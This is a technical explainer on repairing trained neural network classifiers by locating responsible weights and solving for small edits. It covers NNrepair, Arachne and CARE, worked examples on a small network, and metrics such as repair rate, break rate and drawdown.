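# Repairing trained neural network classifiers: locating the responsible weights and solving for small edits

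## The repair problem and how it differs from training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A neural network classifier does this using many numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets from labelled examples. The trained network still misclassifies some inputs, and neural network repair corrects particular errors by changing some of the weights directly. A repair method finds weights that contribute to the errors, then computes small changes to them that fix the failing examples while preserving the results on chosen examples the network already classifies correctly.

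Software engineers also use "repair" more broadly. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) distinguishes repair of the training program, of the training data and of the trained model. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares sixteen methods, including retraining on added or better-chosen data. In work that uses constraint solvers, repair has a narrower meaning, which is editing the weights of a network that has already been trained.

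### A network small enough to check by hand

A network computes in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and adds the products, usually with a constant called the bias. Most neurons then apply an activation function to the sum. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron is "on" for an input if its output is positive and "off" if it is zero. The last layer has one neuron for each class and, in the networks discussed here, no ReLU. Its outputs are the class scores, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

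Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, explain their repair method on a network with two inputs, x0 and x1, two layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two class scores. It has twelve weights, and every bias is zero:

- N0 = ReLU(−x0 + 2x1)
- N1 = ReLU(0.5x0 + x1)
- N2 = ReLU(2N0 − 1.5N1)
- N3 = ReLU(−0.5N0 + 3N1)
- y0 = −1.5N2 + 2N3
- y1 = 2.5N2 + 1.5N3

The answer is class 0 if y0 exceeds y1, and class 1 otherwise. Usman and colleagues take four inputs as correctly classified and a fifth, (1.5, 2), as an error:

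| Input (x0, x1) | N0 | N1 | N2 | N3 | y0 | y1 | Answer | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 0 | −7.875 | 13.125 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.875 | 7 | 12.6875 | 12.6875 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, N0 is −1.5 + 4 = 2.5 and N1 is 0.75 + 2 = 2.75. N2 is then 5 − 4.125 = 0.875, and N3 is −1.25 + 8.25 = 7. Both class scores are 12.6875, and since y0 does not exceed y1, the answer is class 1.

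The table also shows that N2 is off and N3 is on for the two correctly classified class 0 inputs, while both are on for the failing input. N3 alone would give class 0 a lead of 14 to 10.5, but N2's output of 0.875 subtracts 1.3125 from y0 and adds 2.1875 to y1, which cancels the lead exactly. An activation pattern states which neurons in a chosen set are on and which are off, such as "N2 off, N3 on".

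### The problem stated formally

Let θ stand for all the weights of the trained network, and let δ, the edit, be a list of changes of the same length, most of them possibly zero. The failing inputs are examples that the original network gets wrong, and the passing inputs are examples that it gets right. Together they make up the repair set. The cleanest formal version comes from Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, who define it for failing inputs. Passing inputs simply add more conditions of the same form:

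minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the network with weights θ + δ gives x its correct class, for every x in the repair set.

‖δ‖ is the size of the edit, which can be measured with different norms, such as L1, the sum of the absolute changes, or L∞, the largest absolute change. An edit that changes four weights by 0.1 each has size 0.4 in L1 and 0.1 in L∞. Refaeli and Katz require the correct class to win by a small margin, 0.1 in their worked example, to rule out ties like the one above.

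Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* that edits should be small because a minimal change is less likely to disturb inputs on which the network already behaves acceptably. In their experiments, however, even minimal edits sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. They took a digit classifier that had learned unusual labels for 100 secret inputs, as a mark of ownership, and found the smallest last-layer edit that would change the label of each one. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits was 97% before editing. After the smallest L1 edits it averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case, and after the smallest L∞ edits it averaged 87%. The edits were not required to preserve the classifier's output on any passing inputs, and these results are a good reason to add that requirement.

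The problem is easy to write down and hard to solve in full. Suppose that in the small network the weight from N1 to N2 may change by a and the weight from N2 to y0 by b. On the failing input, the contribution of N2 to y0 becomes

(−1.5 + b) · ReLU(0.875 + 2.75a).

Two unknowns now multiply each other, and one of them is inside a function with a bend in it. Goldberger and colleagues therefore allow changes in only one layer at a time. If only the weights into N2 and N3 may change, N0 and N1 are fixed numbers for each input, so the unknowns no longer multiply each other, but they are still inside the function with the bend. If only the weights into y0 and y1 may change, no unknown is inside that function either, and each score is a weighted sum of the unknowns.

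That last case leads to a linear program (LP), the task of minimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities. Solvers can do this in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Goldberger and colleagues give an example in which the last hidden layer outputs 0 and 2, the class scores are −2 and 2, and the first score must become at least as large as the second. Changing the weights from the neuron that outputs 0 doesn't affect the scores. For the other neuron, raising its weight to the first score by 1 and lowering its weight to the second by 1 brings both scores to 0. Any edit to these weights that meets the requirement must change at least one of them by 1 or more. This edit leaves the scores tied, which could be prevented by requiring the first score to exceed the second by a set margin.

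Repairing inner layers requires a method that can handle alternatives, since each ReLU is either on or off. An SMT solver is a program that can do this. It finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or shows that none exist. Given "x > 3, and either x < 1 or 2x = 10", it returns x = 5. If the 10 is changed to a 4, it reports that there is no solution. The number of alternatives makes repair difficult. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that using an SMT solver on a whole network quickly becomes infeasible, even with very few neurons. Repairing even a single inner layer is NP-hard, so no known polynomial-time method works in every case.

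### What training does instead

Training lowers the average loss over the examples rather than meeting a list of conditions. The loss for each example is a number that is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability. Gradient descent lowers the average by making small changes to all the weights.

Training minimizes average loss, which can fall while the loss on an individual example rises. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and is trained with the usual logarithmic loss, so an answer is wrong when its loss is above about 0.69. Its losses on three examples start at 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, an average of 0.73. A round of training changes them to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, an average of 0.43. The classifier now gets the third example right, but it gets the second wrong, which it got right before.

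There are two ways to try to correct a known error by training. Retraining repeats training on the original data with the failing examples added, while fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the existing weights on a small new set of examples. Fine-tuning takes less computation and does not need the original data, which may be private or lost, but Sotoudeh and Thakur point to a higher risk that the network forgets what it had learned from that data. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem as one of control, because fine-tuning optimises a global objective and a step that fixes one failure may change predictions that were correct. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) similarly explains the move from retraining on enlarged datasets towards editing parameters by noting that such retraining does not guarantee the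 repair of a specific defect.

Gradient descent can fix a given list of errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran fine-tuning until it classified every example in the repair set correctly, and it usually succeeded. But it doesn't guarantee success beforehand, and it can't show that a repair is impossible, because a failed run might have worked with a different learning rate. An exact solver can determine whether a repair exists among the edits it is allowed to make. In an experiment with 752 images, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method proved that no edit of the kind they were looking for existed for two of the ten layers they tried.

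The solver's assurance covers only the repair set, however. Usman and colleagues say that NNrepair gives no formal guarantee of better overall accuracy, and they evaluate it statistically on test data, as one would a trained network. They also call for more comparison with retraining and fine-tuning. Repair has a narrower purpose than either. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a complement to full retraining, for cases where one type of error matters and time or data are short.

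### From program repair to NNrepair

The idea came from automated program repair in software engineering. A repair tool typically runs a faulty program on tests that fail and tests that pass, uses the results to find suspicious lines of code, and tries patches until the failing tests pass and the others still do. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this approach to networks with a tool called Arachne. Arachne changes weights instead of lines of code, and considers only the weights that feed the class scores. It looks for new values by particle swarm optimisation, a trial-and-error search in which a population of candidate solutions moves towards the best found so far. On an image classifier, it cut the most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5%. Sohn and colleagues saw such patches as a stopgap until proper retraining was possible.

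Sohn and colleagues also doubted the analogy. A fault in code is a programmer's mistake, whereas a network's errors emerge from training and some are expected. They leave open whether a network has a "fault" to find, and keep the word for convenience. Their caution seems justified, because the small network can be repaired by changing either of two weights. Usman and colleagues change the N1-to-N2 weight from −1.5 to −1.9, which turns N2 off on the failing input. Raising the N3-to-y0 weight from 2 to 2.1 also works, since y0 rises to 13.3875 while y1 stays at 12.6875, and the other four answers do not change. Nothing in the network marks either weight as the defective one. Fault localisation, the scoring of neurons or weights by their contribution to the errors, is therefore best understood as a way of choosing where to edit.

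Goldberger and colleagues adapted formal verification, which normally takes a fixed network and searches for an input that produces an unwanted output. They instead fixed the inputs and built a new network whose inputs are the unknown weight changes. A verification tool then searches for changes within a given size that produce the right answers, and repeating the search with tighter or looser limits narrows down the smallest edit. The method was exact but slow. They tried to make an aircraft collision-avoidance network satisfy a safety property everywhere by repairing each counterexample as it turned up, but stopped the run after several days, during the check that followed the third edit.

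NNrepair, published the following year, combines localisation with constraint solving in four steps. It first locates a few suspicious neurons and the incoming weights that matter most to them. It then runs the network on the repair set with an unknown δ added to each of those weights, so that a neuron's value becomes an expression; on the failing input above, the sum entering N2 is 5 + 2.75(−1.5 + δ). Next, the SMT solver Z3 searches for values of δ that satisfy the constraints for all these inputs. NNrepair does this separately for each class, producing a set of "expert" networks, which the last step combines into one classifier. In last-layer repair, which edits the weights feeding the class scores, the constraints directly require the correct class. In inner-layer repair, which edits an earlier layer, they require an activation pattern typical of the correct class, so a solution makes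 the right answer likely but does not guarantee it.

Ishimoto and colleagues still divide repair methods into those that search for edits, as Arachne does, and those that use a solver. Since 2021, researchers have extended both approaches to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. RepTran searches for edits inside a Transformer, and WARP uses a solver to edit an inner layer of one.

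### Measuring what was fixed and what was broken

A successful solver run classifies all or nearly all of the repair set correctly by construction, so accuracy on that set is a poor measure of success, and the useful measures come from other inputs.

The repair rate is the share of targeted errors on unseen test inputs that the repaired network gets right. The break rate is the share of test inputs the original network got right that the repaired one gets wrong. You et al. measure the same quantity under the name "backward compatibility". In one experiment by Ishimoto et al., on a classifier with 100 classes, the test set contained 21 errors of the targeted type, and the repair fixed 20 of them (95.2%). The break rate was 0.9%, but the original network was right on about 9,100 test images, so the repair broke roughly 80. The two percentages can't be compared directly because they have different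 denominators. The repair may still be worthwhile if the 20 errors were dangerous and the 80 are not.

Drawdown is the number of percentage points by which a repair lowers accuracy on inputs unlike those it targets. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 unusual photographs that such networks commonly misclassify. The best of their single-layer repairs lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93.6% to about 88%, a drawdown of 5.3 points.

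Drift is the broadest of these terms and covers any change in the network's behaviour on inputs the repair was not meant to affect. Break rate and drawdown each measure part of it. After the edit from −1.5 to −1.9 in the small network, the network still assigns the input (0, 1) to class 1, so this input adds nothing to either measure. But its scores have changed from 0.25 and 9.25 to 0.85 and 8.25, reducing the lead of class 1 from 9 to 7.4.

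## Choosing the failing and passing examples

### Defining the error

Before running a repair method, an engineer has to choose which errors to target and collect examples of them with their correct labels. One way is to define the errors by the classes involved. In a digit classifier, for example, the engineer could target a single confusion, such as 1s that the network reads as 7s. A wider target is all the false positives for 7 (other digits read as 7s) or all the false negatives (7s read as other digits). Ishimoto and colleagues tried all three types on classifiers with 100 and 200 classes. Narrow targets leave few examples. One confusion between two classes occurred only 19 times among 10,000 images, and none of their 18 targets had more than 56 failing inputs.

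Errors can also share a cause in the input. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to part of the training data so that the network learns to answer with a chosen class whenever the mark appears. Usman and colleagues poisoned a digit classifier with a white square in the bottom right corner, which made it read marked digits as sevens. It classified 98.63% of ordinary test digits correctly but only 10.38% of marked ones. The failing inputs were marked images that the network got wrong, and the repair used no other information about the trigger. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, point out that repairing a backdoor is harder than blocking it, because the repaired network must give each marked image its correct class, not just avoid the attacker's.

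Adversarial inputs are examples that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Usman and colleagues made them by nudging each pixel in the direction that increases the loss, which lowered a digit classifier's accuracy from 97.87% to 28.37%. Corruption such as fog or motion blur can do as much harm without being deliberate. One classifier that Ma and colleagues tested got 96.29% of clear digits right but only 23.20% of foggy ones. Instead of listing examples, an engineer can also state a requirement for infinitely many inputs, such as all sensor readings within a given range.

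Some failures are not caused by badly trained weights. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that deployed vision models usually fail because something changed when they moved to a new system. The new system may supply the colour channels in the wrong order, for example, or a conversion tool may have stored the weights incorrectly.

Such a fault can be impossible to repair in the wrong layer. Suppose a program swaps the small network's two inputs, so that (0, 1) arrives as (1, 0) and vice versa. The network now misclassifies both but still gets (1, 1) right. N2 and N3 output 0 and 1.5 for (0, 1), and 0 and 4 for (1, 1). Because the network has no biases, the class scores for (1, 1) are always 4/1.5 times those for (0, 1), whatever the last-layer weights are, so both inputs get the same class. A last-layer edit therefore can't correct (0, 1) without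 breaking (1, 1). Swapping the inputs back corrects both errors, as does swapping N0's two input weights with each other and doing the same for N1.

Li and colleagues gave a language-model agent a few hundred labelled images and had it find and undo faults of this kind by editing weights. The agent succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs in which it diagnosed the fault correctly and in none of the 13 in which its diagnosis was wrong. This is a reason to check how inputs reach the network before collecting failing ones.

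### What the passing inputs prevent

Failing inputs alone don't limit what else an edit may change. Suppose a repair of the small network changes the weight from N1 to N2 by δ, and the only requirement is that N2 be off for the failing input (1.5, 2). Any δ of about −0.32 or lower works, because it makes the sum 5 + 2.75(−1.5 + δ) zero or negative. An edit of δ = −3 therefore meets the requirement, but it also turns N2 off for (0, 1). The class scores for that input become 4 and 3, so the network moves it from class 1 to class 0.

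Adding passing inputs helps only if they restrict the edit in the right direction. Usman and colleagues' worked example adds constraints from the two passing inputs of class 0. To keep N2 off, δ must be at most about 0.17 for (1, 1) and at most 1.5 for (1, 0). Both constraints still allow δ = −3. A constraint from the passing input (0, 1), which is in class 1, would rule out that value, because (0, 1) keeps its class only if δ is at least −2.25. Usman and colleagues avoid the problem by also limiting the size of δ, and their solution of −0.4 is safe.

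When NNrepair builds an expert for one class by editing an inner layer, it takes both the failing and the passing inputs only from that class. Usman and colleagues acknowledge that the expert may then assign too many inputs from other classes to that class, and they discard experts that do worse overall than the original network.

Ma and colleagues show that a repair made without passing inputs can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. They gave 50 failing inputs to two methods that use linear programming, Sotoudeh and Thakur's PRDNN and the later APRNN. Both corrected all 50 on a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.5% to 62.0% with PRDNN and to 58.5% with APRNN. The loss varied a great deal, and was about one percentage point on one classifier of everyday objects. Both methods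 can take passing inputs as further constraints, so these figures probably understate what the methods can do.

### Three separate sets of examples

The engineer also needs two sets of examples that are not used in the repair: failures of the targeted kind, to measure the repair rate, and inputs unlike those failures, to measure drawdown.

For each type of corruption, Ma and colleagues split 10,000 corrupted digits into a pool of 1,000, from which they took up to 100 failing inputs for the repair, and a set of 9,000 for testing generalisation. They measured damage on ordinary digits. The results for fog show why both tests are necessary. REASSURE, which attaches a small patch to the network for each failing input, corrected its whole repair set and left accuracy on ordinary digits at 96.29%, but its accuracy on the unseen foggy digits stayed at 23.20%. ProRepair, the method that Ma and colleagues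 propose, raised accuracy on the unseen foggy digits to 81.93% and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 94.54%.

Keeping the sets apart takes care, because different files may contain versions of the same image. The corrupted digits in this experiment come from the same 10,000 images as the ordinary test set. One of the "corruptions" is a control that leaves the images unchanged, so it duplicates the test set exactly. After repair with ProRepair, accuracy appeared to rise by 0.98 points on all 10,000 digits, but by only 0.74 points on the 9,000 outside the pool.

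Generalisation can't be tested for some errors. For example, the 752 unusual photographs that Sotoudeh and Thakur used to repair a network have no common feature that would define a set of similar photographs. In other cases the test set is very small. Ishimoto and colleagues had between 8 and 42 test errors for each target, and with 8 errors, fixing one more raises the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points.

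It also matters whether the network was originally trained on the repair examples. Ishimoto and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images before training, so the network had never seen the images used to repair it. Usman and colleagues took their examples from the training set, where an accurate network makes few errors. Their more accurate digit classifier got 99.81% of about 60,000 training images right, which leaves roughly 114 failing inputs, or about 11 per class.

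Choosing the best of several repairs requires a further set of examples, used only for that choice. Usman and colleagues recommend such a validation set for choosing how to combine the experts. However, their headline figures are the best results on the test sets, so they are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

### How NNrepair selected its examples

For last-layer repair, Usman and colleagues chose five failing and five passing inputs at random for each class and allowed five weights to change. They set these numbers by trial and error. With larger numbers, the solver often found no solution, while smaller numbers might not improve the network.

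Inner-layer repair used more examples and a more selective procedure. Usman and colleagues first trained decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, on the neurons' on-or-off states. For each class, the trees gave activation patterns typical of correct answers and others typical of errors. They then selected all the failing inputs that matched the error pattern and a random sample of the passing inputs that matched the correct pattern, taking 100 more of these than of the failing ones. One small edit can more plausibly correct failures that share a pattern, but the repair ignores failures that don't fit it.

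For poisoned and adversarial inputs, the repair also had to preserve accuracy on normal images. Usman and colleagues tested adding 0, 10, 50 or 100 passing inputs from the normal training set. The table gives their last-layer results on handwritten digits. They tried several ways of combining the experts. For the poisoned network, trusting the most confident expert and merging all the edits into one network gave the same gain but different accuracy on normal images. For adversarial inputs, the figures are for merging.

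| Normal passing inputs added | Gain on poisoned digits (points) | Normal accuracy, most confident expert | Normal accuracy, merged | Gain on adversarial digits (points) | Normal accuracy, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +39.97 | 94.97% | 94.88% | +7.80 | 93.59% |
| 10 | +42.08 | 94.56% | 94.52% | +10.40 | 94.73% |
| 50 | +45.56 | 95.52% | 95.47% | +9.72 | 95.26% |
| 100 | +39.09 | 96.11% | 93.75% | +9.70 | 95.35% |

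Normal accuracy before repair was 98.63% for the poisoned network and 97.87% for the one tested on adversarial digits. Usman and colleagues conclude that adding normal passing inputs tends to reduce both the gain on the targeted errors and the harm to normal accuracy. The adversarial results mostly fit this conclusion, because normal accuracy rises with each addition and the gain slips after 10.

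The results for the poisoned network are less consistent. The gain peaks at 50, and going from 50 to 100 raises normal accuracy with one way of combining the experts but lowers it with the other. Each figure comes from a random choice of examples, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even the best setting left the poisoned network's normal accuracy 2.5 percentage points below its original level, which means about 250 more errors on 10,000 test digits.

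Using more examples also makes repair slower. NNrepair needed 15 to 60 minutes to generate the constraints for each expert, depending on the number of examples, and under a minute to solve them. With 100 extra passing inputs, generating the constraints for an inner layer of the larger image classifiers did not finish within the time limit.

### Which methods need which data

NNrepair needs the original training set but no examples collected later. It uses training examples to learn the activation patterns, score the weights, supply passing inputs and decide which experts to keep. Usman and colleagues say that it can improve a network without new data, by which they mean data collected after training. Ma and colleagues, comparing ten methods, put it among those that need extra data because they count anything beyond the failing inputs as extra. An engineer who had only a trained network and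 a few failing inputs could not run NNrepair as designed.

Other methods in Ma and colleagues' comparison that need extra data include Arachne; I-REPAIR, which locates weights and then fine-tunes them; and VeRe, which uses formal verification to guide the repair. The extra examples don't have to come from the original training set, and I-REPAIR assumes no access to it. Methods that retrain on an enlarged dataset need more data. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* gives two examples: DeepRepair, which adds restyled images that imitate the failures, and FSGMix, which generates new examples resembling the known errors.

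| Data needed besides the network | Methods |
|---|---|
| Failing inputs with correct labels | PRDNN, REASSURE, APRNN, ProRepair |
| Failing inputs and other labelled examples, such as the old training set | Arachne, NNrepair, I-REPAIR, VeRe, RepTran |
| An enlarged training set with altered or generated examples | DeepRepair, FSGMix |

The traffic-sign results suggest that a method that can run on failing inputs alone may still do better when it also has passing ones. ProRepair is designed to avoid the need for passing inputs by leaving the last layers unchanged. It adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent until each failing input produces internal values that the last layers classify correctly.

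Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair with 50 failing inputs on an object classifier that had been poisoned to misclassify images marked with a white square. Accuracy on unseen marked images rose from 12.1% to 89.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. I-REPAIR, which also had 500 clean training images, reached 57.0% on marked images and 84.8% on ordinary ones. ProRepair did much worse against a blended trigger on a 100-class classifier, correctly classifying only 32.8% of unseen marked images.

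### Working with fewer examples

Recent methods can learn a useful correction from very few failures. Ma and colleagues varied the number of failing inputs from 10 to 100 and found that ProRepair generalised better than the other methods across that range. Ishimoto and colleagues fixed 20 of 21 unseen errors using just 19 failing images, along with correctly classified ones. With so few failures, each example has more influence on the repair. *VeRe* (2024) warns that methods which locate the responsible neurons from gradients or causal effects depend heavily on the quality of the failing data.

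When there are many examples, many may be redundant. In the small network, the failing input requires δ to be about −0.32 or lower, and (0, 1) requires it to be at least −2.25. The other three inputs don't narrow this range, so a solver would find the same range of edits from these two examples as from all five.

An engineer can solve for a few examples first and then run the edited network on the rest, which takes little compute. If the network gets any of them wrong, the engineer adds those to the constraints and solves again. If the first few examples have no solution, adding more cannot create one, so the engineer learns early that the repair is impossible with the chosen weights.

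Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating constraint-based neural network repairs by example prioritization and selection* that choosing and ordering the examples speeds up constraint-based repair. Their results varied very little when they repeated the experiment three times. They leave other networks, datasets and repair methods to future work.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) compares ways of finding new failing inputs between rounds of repair. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but stopping at the first failure found was consistently faster overall on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and a digit classifier.

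Choosing examples by how close they are to changing class takes less computation. Of the small network's two passing inputs in class 1, (0, 1) limits δ. Class 1 leads by 9 there, compared with 21 at (−1, 1). *Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization to promote neural network retraining* (2021) applies a similar idea to retraining, prioritizing inputs near class boundaries when there is only time to label some of them.

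## Scoring which weights contribute to the errors

A solver can rarely treat every weight of a classifier as an unknown. In the image classifier that Ishimoto and colleagues repaired, one block of a single layer has about 4.7 million weights. Fault localisation reduces the number of unknowns by scoring each neuron or weight and keeping those with the highest scores. Scoring methods define a weight's responsibility for an error differently, and they can select different weights in the same network.

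### Learning which neurons should be on

NNrepair's inner-layer method starts from the activation patterns of correctly classified inputs. It learns these patterns with a procedure from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, which Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) developed for explaining and verifying networks. They run the network on a large set of inputs and record, for each one, which neurons in a layer are on and which class the network predicts. They then train a decision tree to predict that class from the on/off states. Each split in the tree tests one neuron, so every path from the root to a leaf gives a pattern. Neurons not on the path can be either on or off.

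In the small network, a tree for the layer containing N2 and N3 needs only one split. N2 is off for both passing inputs of class 0 and on for both passing inputs of class 1, so "N2 off" is enough to predict class 0. Usman and colleagues use the longer pattern "N2 off, N3 on".

Gopinath and colleagues keep a pattern only if every input that follows it gets the same class. In their example, the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) each turn on both neurons of a layer, but the network puts them in different classes. "Both on" therefore doesn't determine the class, and the tree yields "first on, second off" instead. They rank the remaining patterns by support, the number of inputs that follow each pattern.

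A pattern learned this way is known to hold only for the sampled inputs, but a verification tool can sometimes prove that it holds for every input. Gopinath and colleagues tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 inputs. Learning the patterns took about 45 seconds per layer. They proved one pattern, which had a support of 109,417 inputs, within five minutes, but only after adding neurons to it twice. NNrepair skips the proof and uses the pattern with the highest support for each class. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a later tool for inferring such properties and includes a first investigation of vision-language models.

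For a failing input, NNrepair marks a neuron as suspicious if its on/off state conflicts with the pattern for the correct class. On the failing input (1.5, 2), it marks only N2, because no other neuron conflicts with the pattern for class 0. In Usman and colleagues' experiments, this comparison marked 1 to 10 neurons in layers of 100 to 512.

A neuron that departs from the pattern may not be contributing to the error. The patterns Usman and colleagues used had an average support of between 1,013 and 2,502 inputs per class, out of about 6,000, so in an accurate network most correctly classified inputs don't follow the pattern either.

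### Counting how often a neuron is on

Software engineers have long ranked suspicious lines of code by how often they run in failing and passing tests. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, apply three of these formulas to neurons. Suppose a neuron is on for f of the F failing inputs and for p of the P passing inputs. Its scores are:

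- Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)
- Ochiai = f / √(F(f + p))
- Barinel = 1 − p/(f + p)

In the small network, N2 is on for the one failing input and two of the four passing inputs, so the three formulas give it scores of 0.67, 0.58 and 0.33. N3 is on for the failing input and three of the passing inputs, and its scores are 0.57, 0.50 and 0.25. All three formulas rank N2 first, but only by a small margin, because the class 1 inputs also turn it on. If we count only the passing inputs from class 0, N2's Tarantula score rises to 1 and N3's falls to 0.5.

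These scores take little compute, since they need one run of the network per input, but they lose a lot of information because they count an output of 0.01 the same as an output of 5. Hashemifar and colleagues partly make up for this by scoring only neurons that matter to the answer. They distribute the class score backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share proportional to its output times its weight. In each layer they keep the smallest set of neurons whose shares together exceed a chosen fraction of the class score.

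Hashemifar and colleagues tested their rankings by generating inputs that strongly activate the suspicious neurons and checking whether the network misclassified them. They reported a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an earlier method that scores neurons without considering how they connect. This is evidence that the suspicious neurons are active when errors occur, but they did not test whether editing the neurons' weights would correct the errors.

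### NNrepair's score for each weight

Once NNrepair has a suspicious neuron, it scores each connection, or edge, that leads into it:

score = (mean of |N · w| over failing inputs) − (mean of |N · w| over passing inputs)

Here N is the output of the neuron at the start of the edge and w is the edge's weight. A high score means the edge carries more on failing inputs than on passing ones. The table shows the score calculations for the two edges into N2.

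| Edge | Weight | Carried on the failing input | Carried on the four passing inputs | Passing mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N0→N2 | 2 | 5 | 2, 0, 4, 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| N1→N2 | −1.5 | 4.125 | 2.25, 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 | 1.3125 | 2.81 |

NNrepair therefore edits the weight from N1 to N2. But the formula uses absolute values, so it ignores whether an edge raises or lowers a neuron's value. N2 contributes to the error by being active. The edge from N0 raises its value by 5, while the edge from N1 lowers it by 4.125. The higher score goes to the edge from N1, which reduces the error. Removing that edge would raise N2 from 0.875 to 5 and put class 1 ahead by 16.5. The repair succeeds because the solver makes the weight more negative, from −1.5 to −1.9.

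For last-layer repair, NNrepair applies the same formula to the edges into the correct class's output node. Usman and colleagues illustrate this on the repaired small network with a new failing input, (0.6, 1). The input belongs in class 1, but the network outputs 5.905 for class 0 and 5.625 for class 1. The edge from N2 to y1 carries 0.825 on this input and an average of 3.575 on the five inputs the network now classifies correctly, so its score is −2.75. The edge from N3 to y1 carries 4.8 and an average of 4.35, so its score is 0.45. NNrepair selects the edge from N3 and raises its weight from 1.5 to 1.6.

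That choice is a good one because class 1's score must rise by 0.28 to match class 0's, which takes an increase of 0.0875 in the weight from N3 but 0.85 in the weight from N2. NNrepair leaves out the edges into y0, although lowering the weight from N3 to y0 by slightly more than 0.0875 would also correct the error.

The score takes little computation because it needs only the outputs of one layer on the failing and passing inputs. Its main weakness is that an edge with a weight near zero carries almost no signal, so it scores near zero even if the neuron feeding it is very active and a small change to the weight would have a large effect.

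### Gradients and forward impact

Arachne gives each last-layer weight two scores, both computed from the failing inputs alone. One is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. The other is the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron that feeds into it. Sohn and colleagues keep the scores separate because the weight with the greatest impact isn't necessarily the cause of the error.

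Arachne ranks the weights by gradient, keeps a fixed number of the top weights and calculates their forward impact. It then selects the Pareto front. A weight belongs to the front unless some other weight is at least as high on both scores and higher on one.

On the small network's failing input, the two classes are tied, so the usual logarithmic loss treats each as having a probability of 0.5. The gradient's size is 3.5 for both weights from N3 and about 0.44 for both weights from N2. The forward impact is 14 for the weight from N3 to y0 and 10.5 for the weight from N3 to y1. The front therefore contains only N3→y0. Raising this weight from 2 to 2.1 corrects the error, even though it contributes more than any other weight to the correct class's score. The edit does not involve N2, whose output creates the tie.

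Arachne is also cheap, since it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each failing input. It has three weaknesses:

- If a weight should rise for one failing input and fall for another, the two gradients partly cancel when Arachne combines them.
- The ranking takes no account of passing inputs, so a weight on which many correct answers depend can come first. Arachne considers passing inputs only later, when it searches for new values.
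- The engineer cannot set the size of the Pareto front. It averaged 11 weights when Ishimoto and colleagues applied Arachne to a Transformer.

### Fixing a neuron's value and watching the output

CARE measures responsibility by intervention. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, define a neuron's causal attribution as

E[y | do(x = β)],

where x is the neuron's output, β is a value at which CARE holds it, and y is a measure of the unwanted behaviour. The letter E stands for an average over sampled inputs. For a backdoor, y is the score of the attacker's chosen class. For unfair decisions, it is the difference between the scores of two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as age. CARE calculates this average for every hidden neuron and selects the top 10%. It then adjusts the weights of those neurons.

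On the small network's failing input, holding N2 at 0 changes the class scores to 14 and 10.5, which corrects the error. Holding N3 at 0 changes them to about −1.3 and 2.2, which puts class 1 clearly ahead. These interventions show that N2 contributes to the error and N3 works against it, a difference that NNrepair's absolute values hide. If the sample includes passing inputs, interventions also reveal side effects, such as the error on (0, 1) caused by holding N2 at 0.

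The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, because each one needs its own set of runs. On a network with 139 neurons that predicts income from census data, CARE used about 12,400 samples and took two minutes to select 13 neurons. For image classifiers with between about 31,000 and 108,000 neurons, Sun and colleagues applied CARE only to the fully connected layers, reasoning that convolutional layers mostly extract local features such as edges and textures.

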